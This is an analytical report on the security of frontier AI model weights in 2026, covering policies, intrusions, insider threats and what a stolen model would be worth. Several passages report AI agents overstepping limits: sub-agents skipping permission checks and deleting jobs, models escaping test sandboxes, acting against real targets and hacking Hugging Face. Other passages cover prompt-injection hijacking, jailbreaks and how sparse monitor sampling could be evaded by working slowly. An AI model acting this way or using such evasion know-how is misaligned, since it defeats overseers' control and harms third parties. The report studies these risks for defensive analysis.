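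Anthropic has some defenses against such people. For example, it requires more than one person to approve access to the weights. But it does not claim that these measures would be enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| What the model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommended security for the industry |
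|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Ambitious security research, and central logs of all critical development work, which AI checks for threats | Roughly SL4, with controls that bind even the chief executive |

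Anthropic explains the gap between the last two columns by arguing that if one developer paused to strengthen its protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It had also expected that it could not on its own achieve strong protection against misuse by states.

An example shows how far this argument applies to theft. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights to thieves in a year. The chance that thieves get at least one model is 19%. If one company cuts its own risk to 1%, the chance falls to about 11%, and if both do, it falls to 2%. One company's effort therefore helps, but much less than effort by both.

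The argument is weaker for a company that is clearly ahead, because a thief can't get an equally good model elsewhere. Anthropic may have been in that position in the summer of 2026. It had disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its best released model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi thought Model 2 was probably the best model in the world.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. The 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommend roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help someone carry out biological or cyber attacks. They recommend SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. SL3 is the level meant to stop well-resourced terrorist groups, so the framework recommends less than that for models that could help such groups attack people. Google may protect its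 weights better than the framework recommends.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists security practices, such as layered defences and strict access management, for models with dangerous abilities. It does not tie these practices to RAND's levels, so it is harder for outsiders to judge which attackers OpenAI expects to stop.

### Legal duties and outside auditors

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. One way for companies to show that they comply is to follow the EU's code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

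Under the code, each company sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, such as terrorists and criminals, as well as insiders. The company decides which other attackers to expect based on what its models can do. The code exempts a model if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

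A company must send the authorities a first report within five days of discovering a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, adds a requirement that large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or modification by insiders or outsiders.

Six US companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported that they will also form internal safety teams, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump in September.

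The auditors will therefore be in place a month before the standards they might check against. The value of their audits will depend largely on whether they test defences or only read about them. An auditor would learn more by hiring a team to attempt a theft than by checking that the company has a policy against theft. The CIA's network and Y-12 had both done well in official reviews before their security failed.

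### Hacktron and Cathedral

In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI, where they reached employee accounts and internal code. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, in which outsiders look for security flaws and report them. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* presented the case as a sign of how vulnerable the leading laboratories are. No public account suggests the researchers obtained model weights.

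The second intrusion was at Anthropic. eSecurity Planet reported in October 2026 that AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, had entered the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion did not expose model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-hunting programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

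Both teams had far fewer resources than a state. Three people from a small firm fall between RAND's attacker categories OC2 and OC3. Their success doesn't show that either company falls short of security level SL3, because RAND's levels concern the theft of model weights, and a company could meet SL3 and still have its salary records stolen.

The intrusions do show that AI can reduce the labour of breaking in. Cathedral's agents needed less than a working day and night. If a break-in takes hours instead of months, an attacker can try many targets and repeat failed attempts with little effort. A terrorist group with one competent hacker would benefit more than a foreign intelligence service, which already has many experts.

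Two successes don't give a success rate, because researchers seldom publicise failed attacks and nobody knows how many teams tried. If only these two teams got in, the rate would be 4% if 50 teams had made similar attempts, but 50% if only four had.

Friendly attackers also behave differently from hostile ones. They have to respect rules about what they may touch, and they usually stop once they have demonstrated a weakness, while a thief could spend months looking for a way from the first system to the next. But researchers who work openly don't have to fear prison if someone notices them, so they can take risks that a spy would avoid.

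### From business systems to model weights

A break-in to business systems is weak evidence about weights because it covers only the first part of a theft. The chance of a theft by this route is

P(theft) = P(entry) × P(weights, given entry)

where entry means getting into any of the company's systems. The two intrusions are evidence about the first factor. The second depends on how well the company separates its office software from the servers that hold its models.

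The intrusions should raise an estimate of the risk of weight theft most for people who had thought entry unlikely. Suppose someone gave a skilled team a 50% chance of getting in and, once inside, a 2% chance of reaching the weights, for a 1% chance of theft. Learning that entry is almost certain could at most double that estimate, to 2%. Someone who had put the chance of entry at 5%, with the same 2% chance of then reaching the weights, would have to raise their estimate twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%. Most security specialists would probably have been closer to the first position, since large companies regularly lose business data.

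The second factor sometimes depends on what the intruder finds. Salary records and private messages could help someone recruiting an insider decide which employee to approach, and RAND's experts considered bribery one of the most promising methods for an OC3 attacker. Internal code might reveal how the company protects its models. An intruder who could also change that code might be able to tamper with a model without copying it.

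Some of an AI company's secrets are valuable even without the model weights. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that recent discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Faisal points out that an adversary who obtained these discoveries, by theft or its own research, could in theory unlock large amounts of sensitive data. A written result like this might fit in a single message, so a limit on outgoing data would not protect it.

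### Spies and job applicants

Companies also worry about outsiders who try to get in by applying for jobs. Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing with the American financial regulator that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), the company also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join.

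The filing is good evidence that such attempts occur, because a company has little reason to invent them. It is weaker evidence of attempts to steal a model, because North Korean computer specialists have applied under false names to companies in many industries, and many of them wanted wages to send home. The filing also omits how many impostors got a job. RAND's experts expected only state operations to have much chance of planting a candidate.

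Companies have responded by hiring former intelligence and counterintelligence officers. Constantin, drawing on a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. In August 2025 it appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff, and a former deputy director of the CIA sits on its national security advisory council.

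The offices have changed too. OpenAI has turnstiles, tented spaces, and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

These measures could make it harder for a stranger to follow someone through a door or overhear a conversation. They would have less effect on a researcher who is allowed in the room. The engineer arrested in October over a recording device at OpenAI worked there. Ifeng, a Chinese news site, reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty. A bug in a meeting room could pick up research ideas or plans, but it couldn't record a model's weights.

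Anthropic's security plans from October 2024, still on its policy page, include regular searches for listening devices. They also include "honeypots", decoys such as fake model weights that raise an alarm when someone opens them. Decoys are particularly useful against insiders, whose presence on the network would not otherwise look suspicious, but they work only if the insider can't tell them from the real files.

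### The December 2026 ratings

The reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 became public on 4 December 2026. The Financial Times attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Faisal reports that Reuters could not independently verify the story. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the rating applied to the companies, not to individual models. A company's best model might therefore be better or worse protected than the rating suggests.

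Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, supported the lower end of the range. She told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about AI, and that the law should require them to do more.

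Anthropic objects that RAND had no access to its internal systems. This makes the rating less certain, but it does not show that the rating is too harsh. An outside assessor could rate a company's security too low by missing a control the company keeps secret, or too high by missing a lapse that only insiders know about.

The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 matters more for terrorism than for espionage. A capable state could probably defeat either level, but a company just below SL3 may have a gap that a well-resourced terrorist group could use. The published accounts don't identify the missing measures. If they concerned insiders, the rating would fit Anthropic's own policy, which excludes from its scope employees who can access the weights.

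### What Anthropic disclosed about its own security

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of security at a leading AI company. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the report's appendix on model weights. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that combine previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no developer of leading models can currently stop such attackers.

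The company lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone gets access to weights, a ban on unapproved programs, and hourly identity checks for the most privileged accounts. Several resemble measures in the SL5 draft, which suggests that companies can adopt parts of that design without waiting for the rest.

Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten controls and did not reveal which six. This secrecy is reasonable, since the men who raided Pelindaba seem to have known about its defences beforehand. But it means readers can't tell which of the controls work well.

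Anthropic also gives three reasons why theft will become harder to prevent:

- It keeps adding computers from different suppliers, whose security is uneven.
- AI improves attackers' skills faster than companies can strengthen their defences.
- As companies close other ways of exploiting a model, such as distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

The third reason means that better safeguards on a public service can increase the danger to the servers behind it. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models have identical weights. Fable 5 is available to the public with filters that block more dangerous requests, while only invited organisations can use Mythos 5. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5, without the filters or the need for an invitation.

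In one incident, outsiders used a restricted model without stealing it. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route stayed open for several weeks and, for about two of them, gave access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut it off within 90 minutes. This ended the contractors' use of the model because they had not reached any weights, but it would not have stopped them from using copied weights.

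In the other, larger lapse on the same platforms, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons blocked nothing in its contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted only by their employers, had about 133 million exchanges with its models. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have caught. A later review of the surviving transcripts found no evidence of concerning misuse.

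In a third case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and no automated monitoring covered any of them. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of other computing jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake by the agent, but has no monitoring record to confirm it. A thief who copied a file from the same computers would not have caused such an obvious disruption.

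Even where monitoring exists, it may look at only a small sample. For one broad category of internal AI use, Anthropic's main monitor examined 0.2% of the traffic. If an agent under an outsider's control needed k interactions to do its work, and the monitor sampled each one independently, the chance that it examined at least one would be

P = 1 - 0.998^k

The chance that the monitor checks at least one interaction is about 10% for 50 interactions and 50% for around 350. The monitor would still have to recognise that interaction as suspicious. It checks most of the traffic from Anthropic's common agent tools at much higher rates, and separate controls guard the weights. An outsider who had corrupted an internal agent would still have good reason to work slowly and use the least watched route.

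Anthropic let a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat its monitoring. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Of everything in the report, this exercise most resembles a nuclear site's mock attack, but it tested whether Anthropic would notice a misbehaving AI rather than a thief.

### Whether a box that leaks outwards also leaks inwards

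In 2026 several models escaped the limits of their tests and entered real computer systems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had done so. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a third party had misconfigured the test environment, which gave the models access to the internet. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September. CNN and The Indian Express reported similar cases at Meta and Google.

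The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. It ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets online. The institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet, so the case is evidence of how they behave when they have access, not a test of how well a barrier holds.

The barrier that failed in Anthropic's July incidents did not protect the model's weights. The model in such a test typically runs outside the test environment, so an intruder in that environment would find only the exercise and its files, and would still have to break into the developer's servers to steal the weights. Giving a program internet access also doesn't automatically let outsiders connect to it.

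These failures are relevant mainly because an organisation that can overlook an unintended way out might also overlook an unintended way in, particularly if the same staff configure both and the same monitoring covers them. Anthropic found the three incidents when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. Thezvi objects that the company did not notice the open connection until events at OpenAI prompted the review. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe.

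An outsider can gain some of an AI agent's access by planting instructions in web pages or messages that the agent reads, if the agent obeys them. Members of Congress asked Anthropic which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar listed this among the questions that the company had not fully answered.

Anthropic offers an economic argument that such hijacking is rare, though it made the argument about agents with fewer safeguards and broad internet access. Anyone who could reliably take over such agents could make money by using them for ordinary work without paying. Nobody is known to have done this on a significant scale, so the practical barriers are probably high. The argument is persuasive about criminals, who need a method that works repeatedly, but less so about a spy or terrorist who needs to hijack one agent once and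 would keep the method secret.

Anthropic has since delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Postponing a release reduces what customers or contractors can do with a model, but it only partly protects against theft. The model's weights may be on fewer servers before release, but a thief can still copy them.

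### No known theft of weights

None of the intrusions, espionage cases or disclosures from 2026 includes a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights. How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone would know. Let h be the probability, before considering the lack of reports, that a company lost its weights during the year. Let d be the probability that the public would have heard about such a theft by now. Given that nobody has heard of one, the probability that it happened anyway is

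P = h(1 - d) / (1 - hd)

With a starting estimate of 20%, the results are:

| Chance that the public would have heard (d) | Remaining chance that a theft happened |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2% |

A year without news of a theft should therefore change the estimate a lot if thefts nearly always become public, but hardly at all if they rarely do.

Anthropic's disclosures suggest that d is low. An outside tip exposed the contractors, deleted jobs exposed the unmonitored agents, and a retrospective review found the test incidents. A careful thief might cause no visible damage, and nobody else might know about the theft to report it. However, these lapses all involved the use of models, and companies watch stored weights more closely. Limits on outgoing data and two-person approval could make the theft of weights easier to notice than a misbehaving agent.

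The public might not hear about a theft even after the company discovers it. The EU's five-day reports go to regulators rather than the public. American rules require publicly traded companies, now including Anthropic, to announce a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The attorney general can allow a delay if an announcement would endanger national security or public safety, and a foreign state's theft of a leading model would be an obvious case for one.

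## Measurements of what a stolen model would be worth

The harm from a theft depends on what the thief could do with the copy and how soon anyone could download an equally good model. Open-weight models help answer both questions, since running one legally takes about the same equipment as running a stolen model of the same size.

### Running the copy

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, as Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes its successor, which Moonshot announced in October 2026, as about the same size. To answer at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in the memory of AI chips. With N weights stored in b bits each, they take up

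M = N × b / 8

bytes. For Kimi K3, that is 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, or 1.4 terabytes if the thief rounds each weight to four bits. Kimi K3 uses only some of its weights for each token, which saves computation but not memory.

NVIDIA's B200, a common AI chip, has a little under 200 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight of them could barely hold the compressed weights and would have almost no room for the text the model is working on, so a thief would want two servers. Prices vary, but suppose that each chip costs $50,000 to buy, including its share of the server, or $5 an hour to rent. A small group might run one copy, and a state a thousand:

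| | Small group, one copy | State, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 16 | 16,000 |
| Cost to buy | $800,000 | $800 million |
| Cost to rent for a month | $58,000 | $58 million |
| Power, without cooling | 29 kilowatts | 29 megawatts |

These are rough estimates. Leading American companies don't publish the size of their models, and one three times as large as Kimi K3 would need about three times as much of everything in the table. Even so, a well-funded terrorist group could afford to run a single copy. The hardware would cost about half of what al-Qaeda reportedly tried to pay for uranium, and it would use about as much power as two dozen American homes. A state could afford a thousand copies, but one subject to American export controls might struggle to find 16,000 spare chips.

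Skill is a smaller obstacle than money, because free software already runs the well-known open models. But a stolen model with an unpublished design would take more work to run.

A small group would also use its machines inefficiently. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Renting 16 chips costs $1,920 a day, which would buy 192 million tokens at that price, or about 2,200 every second. A few people typing questions would use far fewer, although a large team of AI agents might use that many. A small group therefore wouldn't save money by stealing a model. It would have to want abilities it couldn't buy, or privacy from the company selling access.

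### Safeguards after a theft

A stolen copy loses the monitoring and filters that run on the developer's servers, but it still refuses harmful requests until the thief retrains it. Retraining may not be difficult, since UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights.

Open models give some idea of how much protection a stolen model would keep. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which published the work, competes with Z.ai, but other testers have found much the same. UK AISI met little resistance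 when it tested recent open models, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it.

A stolen Claude that the thief had not yet retrained would probably fall somewhere between the open models and the Claude that customers use.

Removing a dangerous ability offers more lasting protection than teaching a model not to use it. According to Maier, Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks on software and reduced it before publishing the weights. A company that keeps its weights private has less reason to do this, because defenders will pay for the ability and filters can block everyone else from using it. A model stolen from such a company may therefore be more dangerous than an equally intelligent one that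 anyone can download.

### How far behind the free models are

A stolen model loses much of its value when a free open model catches up. Raschka (2026) measured how long this takes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that combines many tests into one score. For each open model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score.

On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

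The 93 days include the month since Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and will keep growing until a better open model appears. The more relevant figure for someone who had stolen Fable 5.1 on its release day is the 64 days before anyone could download an equally good model. Several earlier open models took between two and six months to match a closed one. *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives similar average lags of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

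Open models are further behind in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) compared models on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index. GLM-5.3, the best open model when they published in October, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

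In the summer, UK AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on simulated networks, the open model matched a closed one from June, about five months before Kimi's weights came out. Kimi was therefore about five months behind in hacking, though only two months behind overall. Moonshot's decision to weaken Kimi's hacking ability may explain part of the difference, but GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released without meaningful safeguards, was even further behind.

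How long a thief stays ahead also depends on when the theft takes place. Suppose a company finishes a model u months before releasing it, and an open model matches it L months after the release. If a thief copies the weights s months after they are finished and takes d months to get them running, the thief stays ahead for

A = u + L - s - d

months. With two months before release and one month of setting up, the results are:

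| When the theft happens | General abilities (L = 3) | Hacking (L = 6.5) |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the model is finished | 4 months | 7.5 months |
| On the day of release | 2 months | 5.5 months |
| Three months after release | None | 2.5 months |

The formula assumes that the thief never improves the copy. A state with its own AI developers could train the stolen model further and stay ahead for longer, which a terrorist group probably couldn't do.

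### The case for not bothering

These short lags underlie an objection to heavy spending on security. If terrorists can download a nearly equal model in a few months, guarding the original from them seems pointless. Waiting requires no money and carries no risk of arrest, while a theft could fail and alert the police. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's decision to limit who could use its Mythos models.

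People can already do serious harm with free models. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on a popular web browser for about $1,000 each. Running costs are also falling. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the performance of the best models within a year, so a home computer could soon run a model as capable as one that a thief would now need $800,000 of hardware to run.

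Terrorist plots can also be slow. Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway about five years after setting up its first weapons laboratory. A group working that slowly would gain little from having a model two months early. The objection is convincing for a model that has been on sale for some time and has no unusual abilities, and the EU's code of practice already exempts models that are less capable than a freely downloadable one.

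Raschka's figures are much weaker evidence about models that the public has never used, because he compares open models only with released ones. He acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the best model in existence could have a lead months longer than his figures suggest. Nobody outside the company that built it can measure that lead, but a thief inside the network could take that model instead of the one on sale.

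The lag may also be short partly because developers of open models train them on closed models' answers, a practice called distillation. American officials have argued this, and if they are right, open models would fall further behind once companies blocked distillation. In the example above, lengthening L from three months to nine would give someone who stole a model on its release day a lead of eight months instead of two.

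The Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, disputes this. Kimi K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation, and Moonshot credits the earlier Kimi K3's leap to its own design changes. This is good evidence that Chinese developers don't depend entirely on distillation. But distillation may still contribute, because Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, and answers collected before the defences tightened would still have been useful. Nobody can distill a model without access to its answers, so the lag behind a fully contained model might be longer than any of these measurements.

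### Why some months matter more than others

A head start of a few months is most valuable when defenders can use it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone about five months later.

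If terrorists or criminals had stolen Mythos Preview in its first week, they could have searched for the same flaws before anyone fixed them. Stealing it in September would have helped them much less. However, a fix only protects people who install it, and many had not installed the relevant one before WannaCry. Five months' warning is also less useful against a biological weapon, because developing a vaccine or building up hospital supplies can take longer.

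The clearest recent example of an ability worth guarding comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so programmers can't fix them by correcting one piece of software. People have to replace the affected methods with newer ones that rely on different mathematics.

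The companies don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. They told the US government about them, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also tightened security around their most capable models.

Anthropic took a different approach in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them did little harm, and it let other cryptographers learn from them.

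A thief could get the December findings by copying the researchers' notes, or by stealing a model capable of making the discovery and asking it to look for weaknesses. Locking up the notes gives little protection if the model that produced them is easier to steal. The public announcement also helps a thief who steals a model, because it confirms that there are weaknesses to find.

Both companies plan to move their own systems to the newer cryptography in the first half of 2027. They originally expected the move to take several years. A model stolen before then would be worth more than one stolen afterwards, at least to someone attacking those two companies. Other organisations may take much longer, and changing the cryptography doesn't protect messages that a spy has already recorded in encrypted form.

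These discoveries may not stay secret for long. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third laboratory with equally good models could too. Protecting the models is therefore a way to gain time to replace the old cryptography rather than to keep the weaknesses secret permanently.

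States would benefit most from the findings, because they already intercept large amounts of encrypted traffic. A terrorist group would first have to obtain messages worth reading. It might gain more if a criminal or a state turned the findings into a tool and then lost control of it, as happened with EternalBlue.

### How much AI helps novices

A stolen model's value to a small terrorist group depends on how much it helps people who lack expertise. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question in a real laboratory. The 153 participants were recruited around Boston and had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the rest had only the internet.

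The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the participants' access was closer to a thief's than to an ordinary subscriber's.

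On the main measure, completing the three central tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be chance. People with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without it. They also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

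So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

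The trial was easier than a real plot because the laboratory was fully equipped and the materials were on site, whereas terrorists would have to obtain both secretly. But it was also harder in some ways, since a terrorist group could recruit someone with training, work for longer than eight weeks and share tasks between its members. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

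It is also out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Bad advice had therefore held the novices back, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, and a new trial might find a larger effect. How much larger is uncertain, because accurate advice only helps someone who can carry it out.

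The effect is much larger for tasks done on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a trial from the same year in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of security-relevant biology tasks, none of which required laboratory work. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers.

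These trials compare AI with the internet, but a terrorist group deciding whether to steal a model would compare it with the best free one. Suppose a plot has a 1% chance of success with the internet alone, 1.4% with a free model and 2% with a stolen one. The theft then adds 0.6 percentage points, and guarding the weights can't prevent the 0.4 points added by the free model.

In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes a small trial it ran to test whether its new model, Beam, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did. The trial involved no laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the trial was too small to establish that. A larger trial comparing a company's best unreleased model with the best free one would be far better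 evidence of what a thief stands to gain.

### A stolen tool and a freed agent

In all of these trials, a person decides what to do and the AI advises. The trials measure the value of a stolen tool, which is limited by the skill, patience and equipment of whoever holds it. They don't measure what a freed agent pursuing its own aims could do, because such an agent wouldn't need a novice to understand its advice.

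Tests of autonomous hacking come closer to measuring what a stolen model would be worth. UK AISI asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier, then stalled. The network was easier than a real target because it had no defenders trying to stop the attack. UK AISI has since built better-defended networks, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 completed the hardest of them. UK AISI chose the goal in all these tests, so they measure an agent's abilities but not what it would try to do if someone freed it.

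The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face in July, and that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner. Nobody had stolen these models, so OpenAI could still switch them off.

The objection based on free models is also weaker for release than for theft. A free model with the same abilities makes a stolen tool less valuable, because the thief could have used either. It is less reassuring about a freed agent, because two equally capable agents could have very different aims. Someone can already download an open model, connect it to the internet and let it act unsupervised, so releasing a contained AI adds most to the danger if that AI is more capable than the free ones or more inclined to do harm.

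Hardware limits a freed agent as well as a thief. To run elsewhere, an agent the size of Kimi K3 would need about 16 chips for each compressed copy. It would have to earn or steal $58,000 a month to rent them, or break into machines that already had them. If it stayed on its operators' servers, it would pay nothing, but the operators could still turn it off.
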